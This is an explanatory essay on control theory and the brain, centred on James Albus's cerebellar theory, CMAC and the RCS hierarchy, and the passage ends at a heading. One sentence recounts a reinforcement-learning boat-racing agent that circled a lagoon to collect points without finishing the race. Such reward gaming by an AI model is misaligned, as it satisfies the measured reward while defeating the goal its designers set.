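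The curse of dimensionality does not apply when the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty grows with the square of the error. The solution then fits into a few small matrices, and engineers can design the filter and the controller separately and combine them without any loss of performance. Much of control theory's prestige comes from problems that are close enough to this, such as keeping an aircraft level. Handling objects in a kitchen is not, because pushing a cup twice as hard may knock it off the table rather than move it twice as far. Engineers have to approximate solutions to problems of that kind. In RCS, Albus did this by dividing the task among nested control loops, each of which handles a small part.

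### Must a good controller contain a model?

Prediction, filtering and planning all use a model that an engineer has provided. Some theorists have tried to prove that any successful controller must contain a model, even if nobody put one there. Such a proof would strengthen Albus's argument, because a world model would be a necessary part of any intelligent system and not just one designer's preference. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from simple loops between sensing and acting.

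*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things that researchers call world models, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as containing one implicitly. The significance of a theorem that every good controller has a model therefore depends on how the theorem defines a model.

Conant and Ashby's theorem, known as the good regulator theorem, is the most famous attempt. Events S in a system and responses R by a regulator jointly determine an outcome Z. The authors counted regulation as successful when it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, as small as possible:

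H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, but with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 they have only 0.47 bits. So with an optimal regulator, the same event always leads to the same outcome. If several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Its responses are then a function of the events in the system, and Conant and Ashby called such a function a model.

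They concluded from this that model-making, which engineers had regarded as optional, was compulsory. They also claimed that the theorem founded a "theoretical neurology", because it showed what a brain must do to be a good regulator, much as hydraulic engineers know what a heart must do to be a good pump.

The proof does not support these conclusions. Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so a regulator that just copies its input to its output counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) observed in *General agents contain world models* that even a regulator that always does the same thing qualifies as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

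Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A reader in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a city where rubbish tends to pile up whatever the regulator does. Trying to clean the streets would work on some days and fail on others, while doing nothing would leave them reliably filthy, so doing nothing would give the lowest entropy. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success this way. They had, but the definition is still a problem for anyone applying the theorem to survival, because an animal needs good outcomes, not just predictable ones.

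Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a version of the theorem that needs very few assumptions. In their setup, an agent regulates its surroundings successfully if, from some starting point, conditions stay acceptable for ever, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the surroundings could be in. The observer can always choose these beliefs so that they change with new sensor readings as a reasoner's would, except that they may lose some information. This holds even for a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so only one belief. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial and that it belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start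 by building a model.

### Disturbances and the internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a much more precise result in 1976. Suppose an open window cools a room by 1 degree at every step, and a controller corrects half of the error each time. The room settles 2 degrees too cold, because correcting half of that error just offsets the 1-degree loss. An engineer can remove this error by making the controller also keep a running total of past errors and add heat in proportion to it. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it adds exactly 1 degree of heat per step, so the controller has in effect stored the size of the draught.

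This works because the draught is constant and a running total can hold a constant value. If the disturbance rises and falls regularly, like waves rocking a ship, the controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency. Francis and Wonham's internal model principle covers linear systems whose disturbances follow a known kind of rule. In these systems, any controller that removes the error completely, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, must use feedback and contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbance.

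Here the model has real content, because an engineer can find it in the controller. But it may represent only a steady draught, and a controller that is allowed to be off by 2 degrees doesn't need it. The principle is a good guide to designing autopilots, but it gives little reason to think that a mind must represent streets, people and promises.

### Many goals require more knowledge

Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by changing the task. In his version, the regulator must store information in a limited memory before it learns which problem it has to solve, like a doctor who reads a patient's notes in the morning and faces unpredictable questions in the afternoon. If the range of possible problems is wide enough, the smallest memory that allows perfect decisions holds exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the states of the system. This is a substantive model of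 the system, but the proof requires optimal decisions and no wasted memory, and no real brain or computer achieves either.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind also rely on variety but do not require perfection. They consider an agent that receives goals with several steps, such as a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot must be sensitive to how likely the repair is to succeed, so an observer can learn something about that likelihood from its choices.

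The proof turns this idea into a procedure. Suppose a certain action works 70 per cent of the time. The agent must choose between two goals: to have the action succeed at most r times in 100 tries, or to have it succeed more than r times. When r is small, the second goal is easier, so an ideal agent chooses it. The agent switches to the first goal when r reaches 70, and that value of r reveals the probability. By repeating this for every action and state, an outsider can recover a complete table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, without looking inside the agent.

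For an agent whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, on goals with up to n steps, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. Goals a hundred times as long would reduce this bound to 0.007. But for an event with a probability of only 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could behave as though the event never happens. That seems a weakness for anyone worried about rare accidents.

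Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which optimises only the result of its next action need not contain a model. A simple thermostat is therefore not a counterexample, and Brooks may have been right about many simple robots. The theorem is evidence against his claim only when he extends it to all intelligent behaviour.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, however. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must see the whole state at every moment. An experiment in a very small world, randomly generated with 20 states and 5 actions, gave encouraging results. The average error of the recovered model fell as the trained agents mastered longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions.

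Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The extension is delicate, as his own caveats show. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. The agent also has no time limit, so it can meet the goals in the proof by wandering at random after its first choice. Cifuentes says that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, and animals and robots nearly always have limited time.

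Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that an outsider can extract a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The result therefore supports Albus's view that general competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but not his preference for designing the model by hand. A network that acquired the same knowledge through training, without any component labelled "world model", would also satisfy the theorem.

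### What the designer still has to provide

Bellman's equation contains most of what control theory takes as given. The reward r expresses the goal, the state s consists of variables somebody has chosen, and the probabilities P model what actions do. An engineer designing an autopilot knows all three. The goal is to fly level, the variables include height and speed, and the model comes from aerodynamics. For a household robot, working out all three may be most of the problem. Albus, too, left the ultimate goal to the machine's designers and operators.

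Reinforcement learning is the attempt to learn some of these things by trial and error. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. After each action it sees the reward r and the next state s′, and adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 5. The new estimate is then 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. The update is another form of feedback, with α as the fraction of the error to correct. The probabilities P no longer appear, because the learner observes the consequences of its actions and does not have to calculate them in advance.

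Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the right values if the learner keeps a full table, tries every action in every state again and again, and gradually reduces α. A full table brings back the curse of dimensionality, so researchers usually replace it with a neural network that estimates the values of unfamiliar states from similar ones. This gives up the general guarantee of convergence, but the network can also learn which features of the state matter. In 2015 a DeepMind team reported that a program of this kind had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the score and the pixels on the screen, without labels showing which pixels were a ball. Other programs also learn a model and use it to plan.

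The goal is harder to learn. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. The program had maximised its reward, but the researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to try to infer the goal from behaviour, but it requires a model and someone who is already pursuing the goal. Richens and colleagues describe three methods that each need two of the goal, the model and the behaviour to derive the third. Planning derives the behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal, and their own method derives the model.

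### Whether the brain is best described as a controller

Albus called the brain a control system partly on evolutionary grounds. All brains, even the tiniest insect's, control behaviour, while only the most recently evolved show any sign of abstract thought. This is a good argument about what brains are for, but it doesn't establish that control theory is the best way to describe everything they now do.

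Paul Werbos, who worked at the US National Science Foundation, was one of the inventors of backpropagation, which trains a neural network by sending errors backwards through its connections to work out how each one should change. In *The Brain as a Neurocontroller*, Werbos (1994) proposed looking for the laws of learning, much as Newton looked for simple laws of motion instead of describing every object in the universe. These laws might be simple even if what a brain has learned is not. Werbos agreed that nobody could ever record every connection in a brain, but he thought that this was the wrong aim. He expected to find the laws of learning in neurocontrol, the use of neural networks to control things. He believed that engineers with hard control problems were being driven towards some of the same complications that biologists see in the brain.

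He also made a testable prediction that some form of backpropagation almost certainly exists in the brain. One test he suggested was to cut the fibres from one region to another and see whether the first region stops learning. Engineers have since used backpropagation with great success, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether neurons do anything equivalent. In 1994 he thought the mathematics needed to understand intelligence existed "at least on paper", but he admitted that the most advanced designs did not yet work on real systems.

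Some of the best evidence for a control-based view comes from reinforcement learning. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that the firing of certain dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys behaves much like the bracketed error term in Q-learning. The neurons fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the signal instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops. A quantity from a theory of learned control thus corresponds to something experimenters can measure. The finding concerns learning from reward, though, and leaves most of perception, memory and language unexplained.

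The philosopher and engineer Chris Eliasmith argued for control theory on different grounds. In *How we ought to describe computation in the brain* (2010), he compared it with the theory of digital computation, simple dynamical models and statistics. He conceded that any of them could describe what the brain does. Neurons are noisy, so they can pass on only finite information, and even a finite-state machine could in principle reproduce their function. He therefore asked which description is most useful. A good one should connect easily with measurements, divide the brain into meaningful parts, account for the variability of neurons and reveal mechanisms that people can intervene in.

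Control theory does well by these standards. Descriptions in terms of digital computation usually ignore noise, while statistical ones can predict data without identifying a mechanism. But Eliasmith's argument also relies heavily on the assumption that a good description must be unified. Without that assumption, a scientist could use control theory for eye movements and something else for grammar, much as engineers describe a computer's power supply and its software in different terms.

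Control theory also fits most naturally when one part of a system directs another, as a brain directs an arm. When someone adds up a bill in her head, it is much less obvious what controls what. If she forgets to carry the 1, the rules of addition explain her mistake better than an equation for a feedback loop. Eliasmith would accept that explanation as a temporary aid, to be translated eventually into control terms, but the translation probably would not make the mistake easier to understand.

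## The cerebellum as a test of the combined approach

The cerebellum was Albus's best case for combining neuroscience, control theory and computing. He applied all three to one circuit, which produced a prediction about brains and a working controller. The circuit is unusually simple, with a few types of cell repeating in the same arrangement across the whole cerebellar cortex, the outer layer of the cerebellum. In 1967 John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai published a book that described these cells, how they connect, and which of them excite or inhibit the others. No one yet knew what the circuit computed. Marr, then at Cambridge, and Albus, then at NASA, started from this book and independently reached similar answers.

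### How the circuit could learn

When someone lifts a cup, mossy fibres carry information into the cerebellum, such as muscle tension, joint positions, pressure on the skin and commands from the cerebral cortex. They end on granule cells, the most numerous cells in the brain. Each granule cell receives signals from only about four mossy fibres and fires when enough of them are active together, so it responds to a combination, such as a bent elbow with a tight grip.

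Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, called such a combination a codon and showed that this recoding makes similar situations easier to tell apart. If two situations share a fraction f of their active mossy fibres, they share only about f^R of their combinations of R fibres. For example, two situations that share 80 per cent of their active mossy fibres share only about 41 per cent of their combinations of four.

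Albus (1971) made the same point with a small puzzle in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*. No choice of weights lets a cell that adds up two weighted inputs fire when exactly one is active but stay silent when both or neither are. If each of the four cases activates its own granule cells, the problem becomes easy, because the weights for one case no longer affect the others. The cerebellum has at least 100 times as many granule cells as mossy fibres, so it can represent a great many combinations.

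The scheme works best when few granule cells are active at once. Albus suggested about 1 per cent, and proposed that Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells, hold the number steady. A Golgi cell receives signals from mossy fibres and also from the granule cells it inhibits, so it can react both to the input and to its own effect. If M is the firing rate of the mossy fibres and P that of the granule cells, his model gives

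dP/dM = Gr(1 − K·Go) / (1 + Gr·Go)

Gr and Go are the gains of the granule and Golgi cells, or how strongly they amplify their input, and K is the relative strength of the mossy fibres' direct input to the Golgi cells. Albus set both gains to 100. Without Golgi cells, a rise of 1 in M would then raise P by 100. Feedback alone (K = 0) cuts this rise to about 0.01, and adding direct input with K = 0.01 cuts it to zero. The values were guesses, but the calculation shows how researchers could use control theory to propose a function for a type of cell that anatomists had only described.

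The axons of the granule cells, called parallel fibres, then pass through the flat, fan-shaped branches of the Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell adds up the signals from about 200,000 of these fibres, each multiplied by the strength, or weight, of its synapse. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Albus recognised this arrangement as a perceptron, the simple learning network that Frank Rosenblatt had invented in the 1950s.

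A perceptron needs a teaching signal, and the climbing fibre was an obvious candidate for its source. Each Purkinje cell receives a single climbing fibre, which winds around its branches and excites it very strongly, though only about twice a second. Marr and Albus both proposed that when a climbing fibre fires, it changes the synapses of whichever parallel fibres are active at about the same time. After enough practice, the situation would produce the right response without the climbing fibre's signal.

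### Whether learning strengthens or weakens the synapses

Marr thought that the active synapses grow stronger. In his account, the climbing fibre signals a piece of movement that the cerebral cortex has commanded, and the Purkinje cell learns to fire in the same situation and command the movement itself. But Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they connect to, so Marr had to assume that the nervous system somehow turns this inhibition into a command to move.

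Albus thought the synapses grow weaker, which he admitted was counterintuitive. A burst on the climbing fibre makes a Purkinje cell pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds. For the cell to learn to pause on its own, its parallel fibres must excite it less. He also argued that strengthening would be unstable. Firing would strengthen a cell's synapses, which would make it fire more, until every synapse reached its maximum and the cell lost what it had learned. With weakening, each correction shrinks as the error shrinks. Albus thought this fitted the fact that people can keep getting slightly better at a skill over years of practice.

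They also disagreed about capacity. Marr estimated that a Purkinje cell could learn about 200 situations. Albus raised this to about 200,000 by assuming that learning also changes the synapses on neighbouring inhibitory cells, so that the total input to a Purkinje cell could increase or decrease.

In 1982 Ito and his colleagues activated the two inputs to Purkinje cells together and found that the cells then responded less to their parallel fibres, an effect called long-term depression. Albus (1989), in *Marr and Albus Theories of the Cerebellum*, noted that experiments had confirmed the prediction he shared with Marr about where learning happens. They had also disagreed about whether the synapses strengthen or weaken, and the experiments showed weakening. This was impressive because both men had worked out from a wiring diagram and a learning rule what a particular synapse should do, more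 than a decade before anyone saw it happen.

Later experiments showed that parallel fibre synapses on Purkinje cells, which can weaken, can also strengthen when the parallel fibres are active without the climbing fibre. Synapses on stellate cells, a group of inhibitory cells, change in the opposite direction to those on Purkinje cells, whereas Albus had expected most of them to change in the same direction.

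### A memory for controlling robot arms

In 1975 Albus turned the theory into an algorithm, the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC). The usual way to move a robot's hand was to solve equations relating its velocity to the velocities of the joints. In *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus argued that these equations become unmanageable once they include bending parts, shifting loads and signals from touch sensors, although the brain of "the tiniest bird or rodent" handles such problems easily. He proposed looking up the answer in a memory instead. He wanted to copy what the cerebellum does and saw no need to copy its structure.

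Each input to CMAC activates C cells out of a much larger number, and the output is the sum of their weights. During training, the controller compares the output with a target and changes each of the active weights by

Δw = (target − output) / C

Designers often multiply this by a number below 1 to make learning slower and steadier.

Suppose C is 4, all weights start at 0 and the target for one position of a joint is 8. The error is 8, so each of the four active weights rises by 2, and the output for that position becomes 8. The next position along activates three of the same cells and one new one, so its output is 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6, even without training there. A position four or more steps away shares no cells with the first, and its output is still 0. Training CMAC at one position therefore gives it a good estimate for similar positions without affecting dissimilar ones, which suits an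 arm because nearby positions usually need similar commands.

The sharing can also do harm. If the correct output for the second position is 2, its error is −4, and each of its four weights falls by 1. The output for the second position is now correct, but the output for the first has dropped from 8 to 5. Albus called this learning interference. Training the two positions alternately removes it. In this example the error shrinks by a quarter at each turn, from 4 to 3 to 2.25, because the weights of the two cells that the positions do not share gradually come to account for the difference between the outputs.

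CMAC's more serious weakness is that it only eases the curse of dimensionality. For N inputs that can each take R values, it needs roughly C × (R/C)^N cells. With R = 100 and C = 10, two inputs require about 1,000 cells, where a complete table has 10,000 entries. The twelve variables of a six-jointed arm require about 10^13 cells, far fewer than a complete table but still far too many for a computer of 1975. Albus dealt with this by letting many cells share the same physical memory, reasoning that an arm visits only a tiny part of its possible situations. But if two unrelated situations share a memory location, training one disturbs the other.

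CMAC also treats every input as relevant, so someone has to choose the inputs well. Changing a single input by C steps activates a set of cells that shares none with the original set. If an engineer gave an arm a temperature sensor, the arm might be unable to make a movement in a cold workshop that it had learned in a warm one.

CMAC was useful within these limits. In his retrospective, *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus reported that the engineer Thomas Miller had used it for robots that adapt while they work, and that others had used it to learn models of machines for feed-forward control. He also reported that it typically learned at least ten times as fast as backpropagation, which is plausible for small control problems because each step changes only a few weights. For larger tasks, Albus planned to stack the controllers in levels, each turning a command from above into simpler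 commands for the level below. *Data Storage in the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC)* (Albus, 1975) specified that training at one level must be complete, or nearly so, before it starts at the next. An engineer therefore had to decide beforehand what the levels were and what counted as a correct answer at each.

### Testing the granule cells

A working controller is only weak evidence about brains. Better evidence on the theory comes from recordings, mutant animals and maps of the wiring.

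For decades nobody could record from large numbers of granule cells, because they are tiny and tightly packed. Andrea Giovannucci and colleagues (2017) did it with a microscope that detects activity through fluorescence. They trained mice to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air to the eye. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the granule cells they monitored responded around the time of the learned blink, much more than the 1 per cent Albus had suggested.

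The two figures are not quite comparable, because Albus meant the share of cells active at any instant, while fluorescence changes slowly and sums activity over a longer period. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The theory can also hold with somewhat denser activity if different situations still produce clearly different patterns. Frédéric Lanore and colleagues (2021) recorded from hundreds of parallel fibres in head-fixed mice that could run on a wheel, and found activity that varied in many independent ways, as the theory requires. Albus's number looks wrong, but his explanation of why there are so many granule cells may well be right.

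Marr assumed in his calculations that mossy fibres connect to granule cells at random. He said he thought this was false but used it because he had no data for a better model. Tri Nguyen and colleagues (2023) supplied such data by reconstructing part of a mouse's cerebellar cortex from electron microscope images. They found more repetition and selectivity in the connections than chance would produce, both where mossy fibres meet granule cells and where granule cells meet Purkinje cells. In their simulations, this redundancy made the circuit more resistant to noise and reduced its capacity only slightly.

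The finding somewhat changes the purpose attributed to the circuit. Marr and Albus thought it should represent similar situations as differently as possible, but a circuit that did this perfectly would also represent two noisy versions of the same situation differently. An animal needs a compromise because it has to recognise familiar situations as well as notice new ones.

### Testing the change in the synapses

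Martijn Schonewille and colleagues (2011) reported the experiment most damaging to the idea that the cerebellum learns through long-term depression. They tested three kinds of mutant mice whose Purkinje cells lacked this depression. The mice learned normally in a range of tasks, including adapting the reflex that moves the eyes to keep an image steady when the head turns.

Other kinds of change in the cerebellum may have made up for the missing one. *Contribution of Cerebellar Sensorimotor Adaptation to Hippocampal Spatial Memory* points out that Schonewille and colleagues did not rule this out. It is also uncertain whether the mice really lacked depression. *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve* describes later work in which researchers produced depression in cells from such mutants by stimulating them in different ways. In another experiment, researchers used light to block depression temporarily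 in living animals, and the animals' eye reflex adapted less well. This is a better test in one respect, because an animal has less time to compensate for a temporary block than for a mutation it was born with.

*Enhancement of Both Long-Term Depression Induction and Optokinetic Response Adaptation in Mice* takes the opposite approach and describes a mutation that makes depression easier to produce. The reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene grew more in the mutant mice than in normal ones, but the mutants adjusted its timing no better and did no better on tests of coordination. *Occurrence of long-term depression in the cerebellar flocculus during adaptation* reports finding depression in normal animals after they had learned, in the part of the cerebellum that controls eye movements.

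*Purkinje cell intrinsic activity shapes cerebellar development and function* describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers reduced the activity of Purkinje cells themselves. Normal mice learned over five days to reverse the direction of an eye reflex, but the altered mice did not. The altered mice also blinked less often and less fully at a signal that predicted a puff of air, although they could close their eyes normally. The experiment confirms that learning depends on healthy Purkinje cells. It cannot show which synapses store what the animal learns, because the alteration also affected how the cerebellum developed.

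Together, these experiments suggest that depression helps with some kinds of learning and that the cerebellum has other mechanisms too. Albus identified a real mechanism but was wrong to treat it as nearly the only one.

### What the teacher reports

The theory also requires climbing fibres to carry information about errors. Shigeru Kitazawa and colleagues (1998) recorded from monkeys as they reached quickly for a target, and found that climbing-fibre signals reflected how far the hand had missed. In later experiments, just after each reach, researchers electrically stimulated a region that supplies these signals. The monkeys' aim drifted from trial to trial, as if they were correcting an error they had not made. This is strong evidence because the false signal changed the monkeys' later reaches.

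In other tasks the signals fit the theory less well. Climbing fibres respond to rewards and to cues that predict rewards, and sometimes they keep responding after an animal has learned the task. In some experiments they fire more both when a reward is better than expected and when it is worse. Such a signal indicates that something was surprising, but not which way a Purkinje cell should change. By early 2026 specialists still disagreed about whether some climbing fibres carry the kind of prediction error used in reinforcement learning.

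Defenders have responded by proposing a different function for the circuit. Ito had already proposed in 1970 that the cerebellum learns an internal model of the body and its surroundings, which can stand in for slow feedback from the outside world. This idea about what a Purkinje cell might be learning complements Marr and Albus's explanation of how it might learn. Kawato, in *50 Years Since the Marr, Ito, and Albus Models of the Cerebellum*, describes important differences among the three models and says that Ito's strongly influenced experiments on eye movements and conditioning. Sanger and his co-authors (2019) argue that much of the contrary evidence counts only against a narrow reading of the original theory. They propose that Purkinje cells select which incoming signals reach the frontal cortex, in a highly compressed form, and that climbing fibres still provide the training.

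Less sympathetic reviews reject more of Marr's theory. *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* (2016) objects that the theory relied purely on statistical rules of connection and so left out many biological properties that now seem essential. The Japanese review *マーの小脳理論* ("Marr's theory of the cerebellum") judges most of his specific proposals, including the strengthening of synapses and the codons, to be either largely refuted or without positive support. It keeps the idea that the cerebellum learns movements from a teaching signal, but that idea is much less specific than the 1969 theory, so the theory deserves less credit for surviving in this form. Ito's internal model is a better revision because it predicts that the cerebellum contains signals about the future results of a movement, and experimenters have found some.

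### From the cerebellum to the rest of the brain

Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992) built a computer simulation of Marr's theory and called the theory one of the best examples of relating a neural system's function directly to its structure. The combined approach can work, but the cerebellum was a favourable case. It has only one type of output cell, and each of these cells has its own climbing fibre, so a theorist could make a good guess about where the teaching signal enters.

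Albus explained in 1971 why the cerebral cortex is less orderly than the cerebellum. Cells in the visual cortex detect lines, edges and movement even when these shift slightly in the field of view, and he thought this required a tangle of crossing fibres. The cerebellum, in his view, only has to recognise patterns of signals from the body and produce suitable commands. More than half a century later, researchers still dispute how this comparatively tidy circuit learns, which suggests that a theory of the whole brain will not come quickly. The dispute matters less to engineers, since Albus had a usable controller four years after publishing his theory.

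A bigger obstacle is the source of the error signal. The theory explains how a cell can learn a better response once it receives a signal that its response was wrong. For eye movements, the error is easy to find, because the image slips across the retina. It is much harder to say what the error signal would be for someone choosing a career or looking for a proof. Albus himself thought that the signals on climbing fibres were the product of "a great deal of integration through higher centers". If so, the theory of the cerebellum assumes some of the intelligence that a theory of the mind has to explain.

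In 2008 Albus nevertheless extended the idea to the brain in general, writing that groups of neurons "effectively compute by table look-up", with the input as an address and the output as its contents. He gave the cerebellum as a good example. Any fixed relation between inputs and outputs can be described as a table, so we learn very little from this until someone explains how the brain fills in the table and handles new inputs. CMAC handles new inputs by reusing its responses to nearby ones. That is sensible for joint angles, but it can fail for language, where "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by one word and call for opposite actions.

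The theory would explain more if the cerebellum handled thoughts the way it handles movements. By 2026 most specialists accepted that it contributes to thinking and emotion, and the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann has argued that, because its structure is nearly uniform, it performs the same operation in thinking, emotion and movement. On his account, damage to the cerebellum makes thought erratic and poorly judged, much as it makes movement clumsy, but the person can still think. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk and speak late, and her movements were unsteady, but she could hold a conversation. Even a complete theory of the cerebellum would therefore leave most of the abilities of a human mind unexplained.

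## How Albus's architecture joins the parts, and how it performed

The Real-time Control System (RCS) grew out of Albus's plan to stack his cerebellar controllers in levels. With it, he tried to demonstrate his fourth premise, that a single architecture can join the methods of control theory to the design of the brain. His colleague Anthony Barbera built the first version for laboratory robots in the mid-1970s. Later versions ran machine tools, mail-handling centres, mining equipment and undersea vehicles. 4D/RCS, the version for unmanned army vehicles, added a machine-vision method that Ernst Dickmanns had developed in Munich.

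An architecture specifies what each component does and how the components communicate. It can leave the algorithms open, and RCS mostly does. Albus and Barbera wrote in *RCS* (2004) that neural networks, production rules or finite-state machines could all in theory do the computing within the architecture. This freedom helps builders but makes RCS hard to test as a theory of the brain, because almost any finding about how neurons compute would be compatible with it.

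### The four elements and the planning cycle

In 1991 Albus proposed that intelligence has four elements. Sensory processing groups sensor signals into objects and events. World modelling uses these to keep a model of the world up to date. Value judgment computes the cost, benefit and risk of situations and plans, and how much to trust each piece of information. Behaviour generation chooses goals, makes plans and carries them out.

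RCS contains many copies of this group of four, called nodes, arranged in a hierarchy like an army's chain of command. Each node receives commands from only one node above it at a time and sends commands to the nodes below it, but it can share information with nodes elsewhere in the hierarchy. The hierarchy can change from moment to moment. Albus's example is the mouth, which belongs to one subsystem while a person eats and to another while she speaks.

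Every node plans the same way. Behaviour generation proposes a plan, the world model predicts its result, and value judgment scores the prediction. If the new plan scores higher than the best plan so far, it replaces that plan in a buffer. The cycle then starts again.

Suppose a vehicle has to cross a meadow, and its first plan is to drive straight through the tall grass. The world model predicts a journey of 20 seconds with a 10 per cent chance of hitting a hidden stump. If value judgment treats a collision as equal to 300 seconds of delay, the plan scores 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50, where lower is better. The second plan is to follow a track around the edge, which takes 45 seconds with a 1 per cent chance of a collision. It scores 45 + 0.01 × 300 = 48, so it replaces the first plan in the buffer. When the planning time runs out, the vehicle carries out whatever plan is in the buffer, so it always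 has a plan to follow, though it may have missed a better one.

If the designer had set the penalty for a collision at 200 seconds, the two plans would have totaled 40 and 47, and the vehicle would have driven through the grass. The loop can't determine which penalty is right, so someone has to supply it.

### One order on its way down

In *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), Albus gave each level of a vehicle's controller a horizon, which is how far ahead it plans. The last column of the table shows what one vehicle's nodes might do if a commander ordered a small group of vehicles to scout a ridge. The table's horizons are Albus's, and its maps come from a diagram by Albus and Barbera.

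| Level | Horizon | Reach and detail of its map | Its part of the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section | 10 minutes | 5 km, in 40 m squares | Send this vehicle to the ridge and another to watch the road |
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 500 m, in 4 m squares | Go around the left side of the wood |
| Subsystem | 5 seconds | 50 m, in 40 cm squares | Drive between these two trees |
| Primitive | 500 milliseconds | 5 m, in 4 cm squares | Set the speed and the steering angle |
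| Servo | 50 milliseconds | None | Move the steering motor and the throttle |

From the vehicle level down, each node replans ten or twelve times within its own planning horizon. The intervals at successive levels are 5 seconds, 500 milliseconds, 50 milliseconds and 5 milliseconds. If a branch falls across the path, the lower nodes can steer around it long before the vehicle level replans the route.

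The layers reduce the number of map squares needed. Each of the four maps reaches 125 squares from the vehicle. If the maps extend equally in all directions, each has 250 × 250 = 62,500 squares, and the four together have 250,000. A single map with the reach of the largest and the detail of the smallest would have 62.5 billion squares.

### Why each level is about ten times slower

Albus had two reasons for the factor of ten. The first comes from control theory, where nested loops tend to become unstable unless they run at very different speeds. Suppose the vehicle level commands a left turn and checks the result before the level below has had time to act. Because the error remains, the vehicle level commands a sharper turn, like the person in the shower who turns the tap again before the hot water arrives. If the lower loop is ten times faster, its delay is too short to matter.

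The second reason is the size of the search. If a vehicle has three options at each step, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible plans of ten steps and about 5 × 10^47 plans of a hundred steps. If an upper planner instead chooses ten large steps and a lower planner divides each into ten small ones, they need eleven searches of 59,049 plans, or about 650,000 plans in all. Albus therefore wanted each planner to search no more than about ten steps ahead.

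This saving has a drawback, because the upper planner commits to a large step before the lower one has checked whether the step is possible. The upper planner may therefore choose a route through a gap that turns out to be blocked. A search through all the small steps would avoid this, but no computer could finish it.

Stability requires a large difference in speed between levels, but a larger difference makes the search longer. A factor of ten is a reasonable compromise, but neither requirement implies exactly ten, and a factor of 5 or 20 might work as well for some machines.

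In the 1991 paper, Albus drew seven levels covering intervals from 3 milliseconds to one day. A day contains 28.8 million steps of 3 milliseconds. Seven levels of ten steps each would multiply to 10 million steps, and seven levels of about twelve steps each cover the whole day. Albus said he had chosen both ends of the range arbitrarily, so the number seven is not a discovery about minds. He chose 3 milliseconds because it is short enough to reproduce the quickest human reflex. Planning a year ahead would take two or three more levels at the same ratio.

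Albus's architecture depends on two claims, that intelligence has these four elements and that each level differs from the next by about a factor of ten. Both are among the "theorems" he stated without proof. He supported the first by describing what each element does, but this does not show that a mind needs all four or that four are enough. For the second, he cited control theory on the speed of the loops. He thought the instability of nested loops "suggests, perhaps even requires" the ratio between their speeds. He also cited studies of how people group things in space and time to support similar ratios for plans, perception and memory.

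### What the Army built

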